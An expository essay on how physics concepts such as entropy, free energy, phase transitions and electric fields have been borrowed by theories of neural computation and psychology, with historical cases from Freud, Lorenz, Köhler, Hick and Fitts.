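# Physics metaphors in theories of neural computation: what they explained, where they misled, and how to judge them now

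## What is borrowed when a theory of the mind uses physics

Theories of neural computation try to explain how networks of nerve cells, or artificial networks loosely modelled on them, turn signals into perception, memory and behaviour. Since the nineteenth century, theorists have borrowed many of their terms from physics, including energy, field, entropy, temperature, free energy, criticality and phase transition. They later took others, such as bit and channel capacity, from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Some of these terms brought usable mathematics with them and others little more than an association, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the word alone.

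Take entropy. Someone who describes a distracted mind as "high in entropy" usually means that it is disordered. Behind the phrase there is no list of states the mind could be in and no probability for any of them, so nobody could measure the entropy on Monday and find it doubled on Tuesday. Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, used the same word for something they computed from recordings. They studied H1, a cell in the fly's visual system that responds to motion. It signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all alike, so any message lies in their timing. While the fly watched a pattern of stripes jitter from side to side, the researchers divided the recording into bins of 3 milliseconds, noted whether each bin held a spike, and treated every short run of bins as a "word". From the frequency pᵢ of each word they calculated

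H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is Shannon entropy, the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, measured here in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and H1's spikes had about 157 bits per second. The researchers showed the fly the same movement many times. The spikes varied a little between showings, and the entropy of that variation is noise. Subtracting it from the total left 78 bits per second of information about the movement, or 1.8 bits per spike.

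Some neuroscientists held that the exact timing of spikes was noise for the brain to average away. Those numbers are evidence against that view, at least for this cell and these stimuli, because the cell uses half its capacity at millisecond precision. But the numbers depend on the width of the time bins. The entropy rate changed by a factor of roughly 40 between bins of 800 milliseconds and bins of 2 milliseconds. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has objected that information theory "lacks semantics", and the figure of 78 bits per second does measure only how well the spikes distinguish one movement from another, not what either movement means to the fly.

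### Energy, temperature and entropy in physics

Every arrangement of the parts of a physical system has an energy, in joules. A system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T (in kelvin) keeps trading energy with them through the jostling of molecules, and so wanders among its arrangements. Once it has settled into equilibrium, the probability of finding it in arrangement s follows the Boltzmann distribution:

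P(s) = exp(−E(s)/kT) / Z

Here E(s) is the energy of the arrangement and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the exponentials over all arrangements, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Arrangements with lower energy are always more probable, and the temperature determines by how much. The system stays in its lowest-energy arrangement near absolute zero and visits all arrangements almost equally often at very high temperatures.

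Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a macroscopic state. If there are W of them, all equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W. The general formula, S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, has the same form as Shannon's, but Shannon entropy is a pure number of bits (or nats), while thermodynamic entropy is in joules per kelvin. Multiplying bits by k ln 2 converts the units but does not make the two quantities the same. A second of H1's spikes, at 157 bits, converts to about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin. A nanogram of water has an entropy of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ joules per kelvin, more than a trillion times as much. The figure for water counts arrangements of molecules, whereas the figure for spikes counts only patterns of pulses, so a drop in one need not produce a drop in the other.

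Energy and entropy compete, and free energy keeps the score:

F = U − TS

with U the average energy. To see where it comes from, suppose a macroscopic state comprises W arrangements, each of energy E. Its total probability is proportional to W exp(−E/kT), which one can rewrite as exp(−(E − T·k ln W)/kT), or exp(−F/kT). The most probable macroscopic state is therefore the one with the lowest free energy. When T is low, energy decides the matter. When T is high, the number of arrangements does. Statisticians use "free energy" for functions of the same form that have no physical units, often simply −ln Z.

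### A worked example

Suppose a system has two macroscopic states. State A has energy 0 and one arrangement, and state B has energy 1 and 100 arrangements. With Boltzmann's constant set to 1, the free energy of A is 0 and that of B is 1 − T ln 100, where T is the temperature. The two are equal at T = 1/ln 100, about 0.22. Above that temperature, the system is more likely to be in B because B has more arrangements, even though each of them is less probable than A's single arrangement at every temperature.

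The takeover is gentle. The odds of B over A are exp(ln 100 − 1/T), so B has a probability of 40% at T = 0.20 and 65% at T = 0.25. Now take N copies of the system that can only switch together, all in A or all in B. The all-B state has energy N and 100ᴺ arrangements, and the odds become

exp(N(ln 100 − 1/T))

The balance point has not moved, but the switch sharpens quickly:

| Temperature | Probability of B, N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
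|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 1.9% | about 7 in 10¹⁸ |
| 0.21 | 46% | 17% | 0.00002% |
| 0.22 | 51% | 65% | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.999% |

The range of temperatures in which both states are reasonably likely narrows roughly as 1/N. For any finite N, the curve is still smooth when viewed closely enough, and it becomes a true step only as N goes to infinity.

The rule that the copies switch together matters as much as their number, because adding copies that switch independently does not make the change from A to B any sharper. If each copy switched independently, the average share of copies in B would be 40% at T = 0.20 and 65% at T = 0.25, whether there were ten copies or ten billion.

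### Phase transitions

In a real material, forces between neighbouring parts do what the rule did in the example. Iron is the usual case. Each atom has a small magnetic moment, or spin, and neighbouring spins tend to align. Below about 770 °C they line up over long distances and the piece is a magnet. Above that temperature thermal motion wins, and the net magnetization vanishes. The Ising model, which the philosophers of science Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, trace from magnetism to neuroscience, reduces this to spins Sᵢ that take only the values +1 and −1, with the energy

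E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

where a positive coupling Jᵢⱼ lowers the energy whenever spins i and j agree. Ernst Ising solved the model for a one-dimensional chain in the 1920s, found no phase transition, and concluded that there would be none in higher dimensions either. He was wrong: in the 1940s Lars Onsager showed that a flat lattice of the same spins does have one. The episode is a reason to distrust any argument that runs straight from "many interacting units" to "phase transition".

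Temperature is the control parameter in this example, the quantity that one varies to drive the system from one phase to another. Magnetization is the order parameter, the measured quantity that distinguishes the phases. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a compact account of how such a quantity can change, written for readers in machine learning. The probability of finding the order parameter at a value m is proportional to exp(−Λs(m)), where Λ is a large number that grows with the system (it plays the part of N above) and s(m) is a curve whose lowest point marks the phase the system favours. In the simplest case

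s(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive,

and r varies with the control parameter. While r is positive the curve has a single valley at m = 0. When r turns negative two valleys open at m = ±√(−r/u), and they move away from zero smoothly. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition. At the transition itself, where r = 0, the valley floor is flat and the order parameter fluctuates widely. Physicists call this state criticality; in a magnet at its critical temperature, patches of aligned spins exist at all sizes.

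In a first-order transition, two separate valleys exist at once. As the control parameter changes, one sinks below the other, and the favoured value of m jumps. The old valley remains at that point, so the system may stay in it. Carefully cooled water, for example, stays liquid well below 0 °C, though ice has the lower free energy. The system therefore switches at one value of the control parameter when the parameter rises and at another when it falls, an effect called hysteresis. The distinction between first-order and continuous transitions matters in practice, as Lavie and colleagues point out. Fluctuations grow before a continuous transition but need not grow before a first-order one.

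A crossover can look as steep on a graph as a phase transition, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. The independent copies in the example go through a crossover. Strictly, a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. A lump of iron has so many atoms that no instrument could detect the smoothing caused by its finite size. That smoothing matters in a network of a few hundred units, and a steep curve from a network of one size is not enough to tell a phase transition from a crossover.

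### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal along it. The units descend from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of the nerve cell, which left out almost all of the cell's biology. Training adjusts the weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of training examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A network generalizes if it also succeeds on examples it was not trained on. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a mechanism called attention, which computes for each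 token how much to draw on each of the others.

Theorists compare gradient descent to a ball rolling downhill. They use the term "energy landscape" for any function that assigns each state of a system a number that the dynamics tend to lower, even if the number does not measure physical energy.

### Words, equations and joules

Theories of the mind use the concept of energy in three different ways. A person who has "no mental energy left" after an exam is using a borrowed word, a physics term taken for its associations and without its equations. The Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982, uses borrowed equations. Its energy function has the same form as the Ising model's, with nerve cells in place of spins and synapses (the connections between nerve cells) in place of couplings. A physiologist who measures how many joules a brain consumes in an hour applies the concept literally, to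 the physical quantity in its own units.

These uses of physics call for different evidence. Measurement can settle a literal claim. Borrowed equations have to be tested through predictions about the new subject, because their success in physics shows only that the mathematics is sound. Lavie and colleagues, for instance, use the amount of training data as their control parameter and the strength of a particular attention pattern as their order parameter, so their model neither has nor needs a temperature in kelvin. No prediction follows from a borrowed word alone. As far as thermodynamics is concerned, the fly's spike entropy is a borrowed equation, because the formula has the same form but the probabilities are those of spike patterns.

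Problems tend to start when a writer shifts from one use to another. For example, a writer might define an entropy over a network's outputs and then invoke the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated physical system does not decrease. Using the same formula for entropy does not make the law apply to the outputs.

### When an analogy deserves trust

Equations fit a new subject only if it resembles the old one in the right respects, and philosophers disagree about which respects those are. Knuuttila and Loettgers discuss two classic answers in *Magnetized Memories*. One comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who in the 1960s sorted the properties of the things being compared into three groups. Shared properties make up the positive analogy, known differences the negative analogy, and properties that nobody has yet checked the neutral analogy. If we compare a magnet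 with a network of nerve cells, the positive analogy might be that both have many elements that influence one another and can be treated as having two states. The negative analogy might be that two spins act on each other with equal strength, whereas one nerve cell may excite another that has no connection back to it. The neutral analogy might be that the whole network settles into stable patterns, as the magnet does, which still has to be checked. On Hesse's account, the neutral analogy is useful because it supplies new hypotheses, and it seems fair to add that the negative analogy shows where to test them first.

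Hesse also wanted observable resemblances between the two things. The cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner, in the 1980s, gave those much less importance. On her account, a good analogy carries over relations, especially those that form a connected system, such as causal relations or mathematical dependencies. The neuroscientist Brette makes a similar point in *What is computational neuroscience?* by comparing a heart to a pump. The two do not look much alike, but the comparison explains something because valves, liquid and pressure in one stand in the same relations as their counterparts in the other. Brette compares a good metaphor to what mathematicians call a morphism, a map that preserves structure. Calling sensory signals "input", movements "output" and whatever lies between "an algorithm" merely renames the parts. Such a map preserves no structure, so nothing follows from the new names.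 Using "entropy" for a distracted mind fails in the same way, because it keeps none of the definite relations that entropy has to energy and temperature in physics.

However, Gentner's account takes the structure of each subject as given, even though the structure one finds depends on how one chooses to describe the subject. Knuuttila and Loettgers draw on the philosopher Paul Bartha, who adds two requirements. There must be an explicit link in the source between the known similarities and the property one wants to infer. There must also be good reason to expect that link to hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

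Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, propose that modellers carry model templates from field to field. A model template combines a mathematical structure with an ontology (the basic objects and their relations), typical behaviours, concepts and standard questions. The Ising model spread because it came with the general idea of cooperative phenomena, large-scale order that arises from interactions between small parts. A modeller who sees memory or a financial market as a case of cooperation has a reason to try the equations, and adopts the terms "phase transition", "order parameter" and "symmetry breaking" along with them.

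That explains why borrowed concepts are so productive, and also how they can mislead, because they may be applied to systems that have nothing corresponding to them. Knuuttila and Loettgers themselves say that in the Hopfield model, concepts such as temperature and phase transition "do not map onto any empirical properties of neural networks". They report a similar problem in network science. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert tied their model of networks with a few highly connected hubs to the statistical physics of phase transitions, and used the connection to argue that such networks are nearly universal. Critics replied that the characteristic distribution of links is hard to identify in real data, and that researchers who see only part of a network cannot safely infer the shape of the whole.

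The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of templates that cross disciplines, wants modellers to rely less on resemblance. He argues that they can sometimes state the assumptions behind a template and apply it explicitly, without appealing to similarity (Humphreys 2019). Knuuttila and Loettgers answer that this is often impractical, since it is hard to see how anyone could check the assumptions of the Hopfield model against a brain. Their account is probably the better description of how scientists come upon models, but Humphreys' demand is the safer standard for deciding whether to believe one. The difficulty of meeting that standard for brains is a reason to have less confidence in the models. The assumptions are easier to check in artificial networks, where a researcher can read every weight and rerun the training.

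### The reflex theory as a warning

Borrowing from physics can also fail because it simplifies too much. *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (Chirimuuta, 2021) gives an example. In the first three decades of the twentieth century, many physiologists and psychologists held that all behaviour consists of reflexes, which are fixed responses to stimuli, such as blinking at an approaching object. Jacques Loeb and Ivan Pavlov took their method from the physical sciences, above all from mechanics. The method was to find a system's simple components and then reassemble the whole from them, and reflexes were to be the atoms of the nervous system.

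Reflexes were too unstable to serve as atoms. The knee jerk changed with posture and attention. Charles Sherrington, a leading figure in the field, found that the area of skin from which he could trigger a dog's scratch reflex shifted from day to day. When an expected response failed to appear, theorists attributed the failure to "inhibition", often without independent evidence of it. Pavlov explained a dog's restlessness in confinement by a "freedom reflex", which only renamed the behaviour. Critics such as the neurologist Kurt Goldstein added that the clean results came from animals without a working brain, or from dogs shut in isolation chambers, and might be products of those conditions.

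B. F. Skinner defended the theory more modestly. He treated the reflex as a correlation between stimulus and response that was useful for controlling behaviour, and did not claim that behaviour was really made of reflexes. Chirimuuta accepts that this version escapes much of the criticism, and judges it by its own standard, practical success. In practice it did poorly. Keller and Marian Breland, two of Skinner's former assistants, tried to train animals of many species for commercial shows, and found that instinctive behaviour kept disrupting the routines they had taught.

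The reflex theorists borrowed a method from physics but no equations, so their failure does not show that an energy function or a phase diagram will fail too. The philosopher Oron Shagrir raised another objection with Chirimuuta after a talk on the subject: science cannot do without simplification, and one bad example does not discredit the practice. She agreed, but she objects to particular simplifications that physicists developed for objects much simpler than brains, and to the habit of forgetting what they leave out. She quotes John von Neumann, who made the same complaint early on about McCulloch and Pitts's proof that networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations. He observed that the proof did not show that real nervous systems work that way, or that the functions of the cell missing from the model are inessential.

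## Energy and electric fields as explanations of behaviour

In the 1840s a group of young German physiologists, including Hermann von Helmholtz, Emil du Bois-Reymond and Ernst Brücke, set out to explain living bodies by physics and chemistry alone. Earlier German naturalists had held that life depends on "vital forces" of its own. As Nigro (2020) relates in *The Brain Electric*, du Bois-Reymond and Helmholtz rejected such forces, and du Bois-Reymond studied electric currents in the nerves and muscles of frogs' legs to find physical causes. Helmholtz had a strong argument against vital forces in the conservation of energy, which he still called "force" in 1847. A swing at the top of its arc has potential energy, which turns into energy of motion on the way down and back again on the way up. Without friction, the total never changes. A vital force that kept a body going without running down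 would make the body a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out.

The concept of energy applied literally to the body. The physician Robert Mayer noticed in Java that a patient's blood was unusually bright red, and inferred that people burn less oxygen where the air is warm. He later calculated how much mechanical work corresponds to a given amount of heat. Physiologists could then, in principle, measure the food a body burned, the heat it gave off and the work it did. The energy from the food had to equal the heat and work combined.

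### Freud's quantity

Sigmund Freud trained in Brücke's laboratory in Vienna, and *The Epistemological Foundations of Freud's Energetics Model* (2018) traces his idea of nervous energy to Helmholtz's school. This influence is clear in *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, a manuscript from the autumn of 1895. In it, Freud (1895) proposed to treat mental processes as states of material particles, the nerve cells, which hold or pass on a quantity called Q that obeys the general laws of motion. He got the idea from patients with hysteria and obsessional neurosis. Some of their thoughts seemed far too intense, and the intensity could move to a substitute or turn into a bodily symptom, as if something were flowing.

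Q enters the nervous system from the senses and from the body's own needs. Nerve cells tend to get rid of it, which Freud called the principle of neuronic inertia. The simplest way is a reflex, in which Q comes in through a sensory nerve and goes out through a muscle. An animal can run away from an outside stimulus, but not from hunger. Hunger stops only when the animal finds food, and that takes more effort than the hunger itself supplies, so the system has to keep some Q in reserve. Resistances at the junctions between cells, the "contact-barriers", hold the reserve in place. Physiologists named these junctions synapses two years later. Q lowers each barrier it crosses, and memory consists of the resulting differences between barriers. Pain is a flood of Q too large for the barriers to hold.

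The account of memory has held up well. Nigro describes the theory that the psychologist Donald Hebb published half a century later, in which activity changes the connections between cells and the changed connections are what the animal has learned. But that idea requires only activity and connections, not a stored quantity that presses for release.

Freud admitted that he did not know the absolute size of the quantities passing between cells. He assumed that they were small, about the size of the resistance at the barriers, because he could then explain, without supposing two kinds of cell, why some cells retain Q and others let it through. He thought that the energy reaching the sense organs might one day provide an estimate, so in 1895 he meant Q to be physical. He soon lost faith in the theory, writing by the end of November that he no longer understood the state of mind in which he had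 "concocted the psychology". He seems never to have finished the part on repression, which he considered the heart of the problem.

Later physiology also counted against Freud's theory. *Expected Free Energy Formalizes Conflict Underlying Defense in Freudian Psychoanalysis* (2018) lists the usual objections: brain science has produced no sound evidence for the processes Freud described, and nerve impulses vary in frequency but not in strength. Equating Q with the frequency of impulses does not solve the problem, because impulses are not conserved. A nerve cell powers each impulse from its own energy supply, and an arriving impulse may set off several new ones or none, so there is no quantity that must either stay in the system or be discharged.

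Freud dropped nerve cells from his theory but kept the energy, which became "psychical energy" and no longer had a location in the body where anyone could look for it. In the 1895 manuscript, discharge was pleasant and accumulation unpleasant. By *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), as *Hierarchical Recursive Organization and the Free Energy Principle* (2017) points out, discharge could also be unpleasant, and a "preconscious gate" let through only the pleasant kind. Freud could not explain how the gate separated the two. Because discharge could now feel pleasant or unpleasant, no report of how it felt could contradict the theory.

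### Lorenz's tank

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the zoological study of animal behaviour), proposed a similar mechanism around 1950 and drew it as plumbing. Fluid drips steadily into a tank. A spring holds the outlet valve shut until the fluid's pressure and a weight pulling on the valve from outside together open it. The fluid stands for the motivational energy of one behaviour, and the weight for a stimulus such as the sight of a rival.

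In this model, the longer an animal has gone without a behaviour, the weaker the stimulus it needs, and when the tank is full it may act with no stimulus. Acting drains the tank, so the animal loses interest. If something prevents the behaviour, the energy builds up until it spills over into inappropriate and damaging behaviour. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a 2023 paper on farm animal welfare, describes the model as once influential and now largely discarded, but adds that the time course of some behaviours does fit it. Chickens prevented from dust-bathing and cows prevented from lying down do so more afterwards, much as people sleep longer after a bad night.

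Still, the fluid had no unit, and its level could be judged only from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The ethologist Robert Hinde attacked such models in several papers between 1956 and 1960, the last of them titled "Energy models of motivation". Beer (1964), in *Ethology*, sets out the case. "Damming up" and "sparking over" were properties of water pipes and electrical circuits that nerves were already known to lack. And if a single level drives a behaviour, every measure of the behaviour should vary with that level: how often the animal performs it, how intensely, how soon after the stimulus, for how long, and how strong a stimulus it takes to start or stop it. Hinde found that these measures often agreed poorly. Beer found the same in incubating gulls, where one measure of the "tendency to incubate" could contradict another.

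Hinde also studied how chaffinches gradually stop mobbing a predator they see repeatedly. On Lorenz's model, they should stop because the tank is running dry and start again once it has refilled. To account for the results, Hinde needed several processes, whose effects wore off over seconds, minutes or weeks. Some weakened the response and others strengthened it, and only some were specific to the stimulus. One could add a separate tank for each process, but the model had been appealing because it needed only one.

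The model also gave the wrong account of why behaviour ends. Lorenz held that an act stops because performing it has used up its energy. Ethologists in the 1950s found that many sequences of behaviour end when the animal encounters a particular pattern of stimulation, whether or not it has made any vigorous effort. In experiments on dogs with a surgical opening in the gullet, the sensations that eating or drinking produced in the mouth, gullet and stomach ended the bout, although the dogs were not tired and still needed food and water.

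Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt had shown how such feedback might work, in an experiment on flies that Beer also describes. A fly turns to follow a pattern of stripes moving past it, but it does not turn when its own movement sweeps the stripes across its eyes. Reflex theorists explained this, as they had often explained other exceptions, by saying that moving inhibits the reflex. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt suggested instead that the fly's nervous system compares the visual change with the change its own movement should cause, and corrects any difference. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and glued it in place. If movement simply inhibited the reflex, the fly should have moved about normally. Instead, it spun in small circles until it was exhausted, because every correction now made the error larger. A thermostat works on the same principle, and we can explain why it turns the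 heating off without supposing that some drive to heat has run out.

Ethologists had anticipated some of these problems. A conference in Cambridge in 1949 recommended replacing Lorenz's energy with "specific action potential", later called "tendency", which meant only how likely an animal was to perform a behaviour in a given situation. This definition was safe but explained nothing. Beer compares it to resistance in Ohm's law, which is at first just the ratio of voltage to current. Resistance becomes an explanation when someone adds that electrons meet obstacles in the wire, which could be false. In practice, ethologists used "tendency" both to describe behaviour and to explain it. Two of them first used "approach tendency" for the probability that a tern would approach its nest, then cited the tendency as the reason for the approach. Hinde described a general dilemma, that a model misleads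 if it has properties the real system lacks, but only restates the observations if it has no properties beyond those already observed.

### Köhler's currents

Another theory from physics grew out of an experiment on motion. In 1912 the psychologist Max Wertheimer showed three observers two white strips in quick succession. According to *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012), the observers saw one strip and then the other when the interval was about 200 milliseconds, and both at once when it was about 30. At about 60 milliseconds they saw a single strip move, and at slightly less than that they saw pure movement, without a moving object. Wertheimer concluded that perception does not consist of separate sensations added together, and he suggested that a kind of short circuit in the brain joined the two excitations. His conclusion became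 the basis of Gestalt psychology, which takes organized wholes as the units of perception.

In 1920, Wolfgang Köhler proposed a physical theory of how we perceive shapes. The path of an electric current through a conducting medium depends on conditions everywhere in the medium, so a change in one place alters the whole pattern. Köhler thought that perceived shapes behave in the same way because they rest on such currents. Neisser (2002) explains in his memoir *Wolfgang Köhler* that Köhler meant real currents flowing across regions of cortex, outside the usual paths from cell to cell. Köhler held that the world looks as it does because the currents have the same structure, a principle he called isomorphism. The relations between parts of the current had to match the relations between parts of the percept, but a triangle did not have to produce a triangular current.

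Köhler assumed that the currents obeyed the ordinary laws of conduction, so he could derive further predictions from them. A current can change the conductivity of the medium it flows through, and this diverts later currents. So if someone stares at a figure for a long time, figures that appear afterwards should look displaced or distorted. Köhler and Hans Wallach found that they did, though Neisser doubts that currents are the best explanation. In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held recorded currents from electrodes on the back of people's heads while an object moved to and fro in front of them, and the direction of the current changed in step with the object. This was good evidence that currents accompany vision, but they might be only a by-product of it. Testing whether vision depends on the currents required disturbing them.

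In 1951, Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested Köhler's theory that electric currents in the cortex underlie perception. They inserted metal strips and pins into large regions of the visual cortex of rhesus monkeys. Metal conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents. If Köhler was right, familiar shapes should then have looked badly distorted to the monkeys. Wagemans and colleagues report that the monkeys could still tell apart the shapes they had learned.

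The neurobiologist Roger Sperry and his colleagues tried several kinds of interference in cats, which Sperry described in 1957:

| What they did to the visual cortex | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filled it with pieces of tantalum wire | Short-circuit the currents | No measurable effect on any visual reaction, including difficult discriminations learned beforehand |
| Inserted plates of mica, an insulator | Block the currents | Some impairment, which in controls went with tissue damage and not with insulation |
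| Sliced it with many crisscross cuts | Interrupt sideways conduction by nerve fibres | Negligible effect in two cats; slight loss in a third with the densest cuts |

Tantalum is biologically inert, and the wires stayed in place for months without harming the animals. In the third of the cats with cuts, the researchers made as many cuts as they could, as close together as possible. Four weeks later, the animal was only one or two steps below its old level on their scale of difficulty. After several months, it could pick out a triangle from a set of similar shapes, and it readily learned a new size discrimination.

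The wires and the mica make a stronger case together than either does alone. A defender of the theory could say that little current entered the wires because the metal made poor contact with the tissue. That objection does not apply to the mica, which works by blocking current. Tissue damage complicates the mica result, but the wires caused no such impairment. The slicing is weaker evidence about fields because current can still pass through the fluid or scar that fills a cut, although Wagemans and colleagues also count it against Köhler. Cuts do sever nerve fibres, and Sperry used the result to argue against an important role for nerve signals that spread sideways within the cortex.

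Another experiment from the same laboratory makes it less likely that such tests were generally too easy to reveal badly distorted vision. Ronald Myers cut the crossing fibres of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals only to its own side of the brain, and trained cats with one eye covered. When he switched the cover, the cats could also do the task with the untrained eye. If he had first cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, the training did not carry over at all. Cutting these fibres had a large and obvious effect on visual discrimination, while dozens of wires in the supposed path of the currents had none.

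Köhler published a reply in 1965, with counterarguments and proposals for further experiments, but Wagemans and colleagues say that most scientists ignored it and considered the matter closed. That may have been a little hasty, because the earlier experiments showed that cats and monkeys can recognize shapes without an undisturbed pattern of current across the visual cortex, but did not rule out an effect of electric fields on nerve cells.

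### Why one theory could be refuted

Nobody could have tested Freud's psychical energy in the same way, because it had no known location where a wire could be placed. Köhler's theory specified a physical quantity in a known place, and experiments discredited it within a few years of his recordings with Held. Lorenz's model was harder to test than Köhler's but easier than Freud's. Hinde's measurements counted against it only as long as its defenders held to one tank with one level. They could always add a tank, or retreat to "tendency" and say that they had never claimed more. So no single result ended the energy models, which faded as researchers found feedback and separate causes more useful.

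One of Köhler's own ideas was hard to test. Physical systems tend towards states of minimum energy, and he wanted a corresponding rule for perception. The Gestalt psychologists' law of Prägnanz holds that we see the simplest and most regular organization that the conditions allow. The law is circular if "simplest" means whatever people turn out to see. Neisser writes that Köhler knew this and was embarrassed by it. In 1952 Köhler was still looking for a better definition, and he set the problem to a seminar at Swarthmore College. Neisser, who was one of the students, does not recall that they had anything useful to say. The wire experiments that discredited Köhler's theory of electric currents in the brain did not count against the law of Prägnanz, because the law made no claim about currents.

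### What was left

The Gestalt psychologists' observations did not depend on their physics. In 1923 Wertheimer described how people see elements as belonging together when they are close together, look alike, move together or lie along a smooth line. Researchers have since quantified some of these rules. When a lattice of dots can be seen as rows running in different directions, the rows people see depend on the relative distances between the dots, not on the angle between the rows. If the dots also differ in appearance, the effects of proximity and similarity add up. Köhler also had a more abstract idea, that the brain is a system that settles as a whole. Wagemans and colleagues see a descendant of this idea in networks with feedback that come to rest in a state of minimum "energy", though this energy is a number computed from the state of the network.

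Electric fields have also regained a modest explanatory role. When a nerve cell is active, current flows through the fluid around it, and the resulting field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of neighbouring cells without passing through a synapse. This effect is called ephaptic coupling. In slices of cortex the change is a fraction of a millivolt, whereas a resting cell typically needs a change of 10 millivolts or more to fire. The field therefore cannot make a resting cell fire by itself, but it can change when a cell already close to firing does so, and it may help groups of cells fire in step. Sperry's wires and plates probably left much of this local influence intact, so his results do not rule it out.

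## Channel capacity and coding in psychology and neuroscience

While Lashley and Sperry were testing Köhler's currents, many psychologists took up information theory, in which the physical make-up of the brain did not matter. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had worked out how much information a telephone line or radio link can carry. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) divided every communication system into the same parts. A source selects a message from a set of possible messages, a transmitter encodes it as a signal, the signal passes through a channel that may add noise, and a receiver reconstructs the message. Meaning plays no part in the theory, because the system has to work for whichever message the source selects.

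The information that gets through is the uncertainty about the signal X before anything arrives, minus the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Strong and colleagues calculated the information rate of the fly's spikes. A channel's capacity is the highest such rate it can achieve, over all ways of choosing how often to use each signal. Shannon's example is a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random. About 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the receiver does not know which ones are wrong. That uncertainty reduces the information rate from 1,000 bits a second to 919. If the channel flipped half the digits at random, it would transmit no information, even though half the digits would still be correct by chance.

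The obvious way to reduce errors from noise is to repeat each digit. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the errors to about 3 in 10,000, but also cuts the speed to 333 digits a second. Shannon proved that at any fixed rate below 919 bits a second, some code can make errors as rare as desired, and that no code can do so above that rate. Such codes work on long blocks, so the transmitter has to collect many digits before it sends any, and the receiver has to wait for the whole block before decoding it. Capacity is therefore a limit on what the best code could achieve if delay were unrestricted. It does not predict how well a device will do if it must deal with each signal as it arrives.

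### Reaction times, aimed movements and judgements

Psychologists soon measured people as if they were communication channels. The psychologist George Miller joked that some of them were using words like "noise" and "channel capacity" in surprising contexts, but they also had formulas and data.

In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick reported how long people take to press the right key when one of several lamps comes on. With n equally likely lamps, the average time was close to

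RT = b log₂(n + 1)

so each doubling of the number of lamps adds roughly the same delay. The extra 1 allows for uncertainty about whether a lamp has come on at all. The formula also fitted data that Julius Merkel had published in 1885, in which the average rose from about 0.19 seconds for one possible signal to about 0.62 seconds for ten. With b = 0.18 seconds, the formula gives 0.18 and 0.62. Ray Hyman then made some signals more frequent than others, and average times fell roughly in step with the entropy. A simple count of the alternatives could not have predicted that.

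Hick concluded that people gain information at a constant rate, like a channel working at capacity. Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, accepts that a person pressing keys in response to lamps is a communication system, but argues that the step to capacity needs assumptions that do not match the experiment. To approach capacity, Hick's subjects would have had to save up a run of signals and answer them as a block, but they answered each lamp before they saw the next. People are also not good at storing such runs. In an experiment by Kirchner that Laming cites, students were always right when responding to the current light, but only 93% right when responding to the light two places back and 70% right at three places. Laming had himself published a book in 1968 that derived reaction times from information theory, an approach he later called hopeless.

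The law also fails in some conditions where the entropy is the same. In J. A. Leonard's experiment, the signal was a vibration under the finger that had to respond, and people took about as long with eight alternatives as with two. Wifall, in *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance*, replicated Hick's law with new stimuli, but found that when people answered visual signals aloud, uncertainty about the response accounted for most of the effect. Liu, Gori and colleagues, in *How Relevant is Hick’s Law for HCI?*, question how useful the law is for designing computer interfaces.

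A logarithmic rise in response time with the number of alternatives, n, is weak evidence for a channel, because other mechanisms produce it too. Suppose the brain checks all n alternatives at once, each check takes an independent random time from the same exponential distribution, and the response has to wait for the slowest check. The average wait is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows almost exactly as a logarithm once n is large.

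Paul Fitts's law for aimed movement, from 1954, has the same weakness. Fitts had people tap a stylus back and forth between two metal strips as fast as they could. The time per movement fitted

MT = a + b log₂(2D/W)

where D is the distance between the strips and W is their width. He called the logarithm the index of difficulty and measured it in bits, treating distance as the signal and the width of the target as the noise it could tolerate. A strip 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Halving the width adds one bit, as does doubling the distance. The law has held up remarkably well, and designers of computer interfaces still use it. But one can also derive it from a series of corrections, as Edward Crossman and Peter Goodeve did in the 1960s. If each correction covers half the distance still left, then D/2ᵏ remains after k corrections, and the hand is on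 target when that is less than W/2. This takes log₂(2D/W) corrections. The derivation needs no channel, only feedback of the kind von Holst and Mittelstaedt found in flies.

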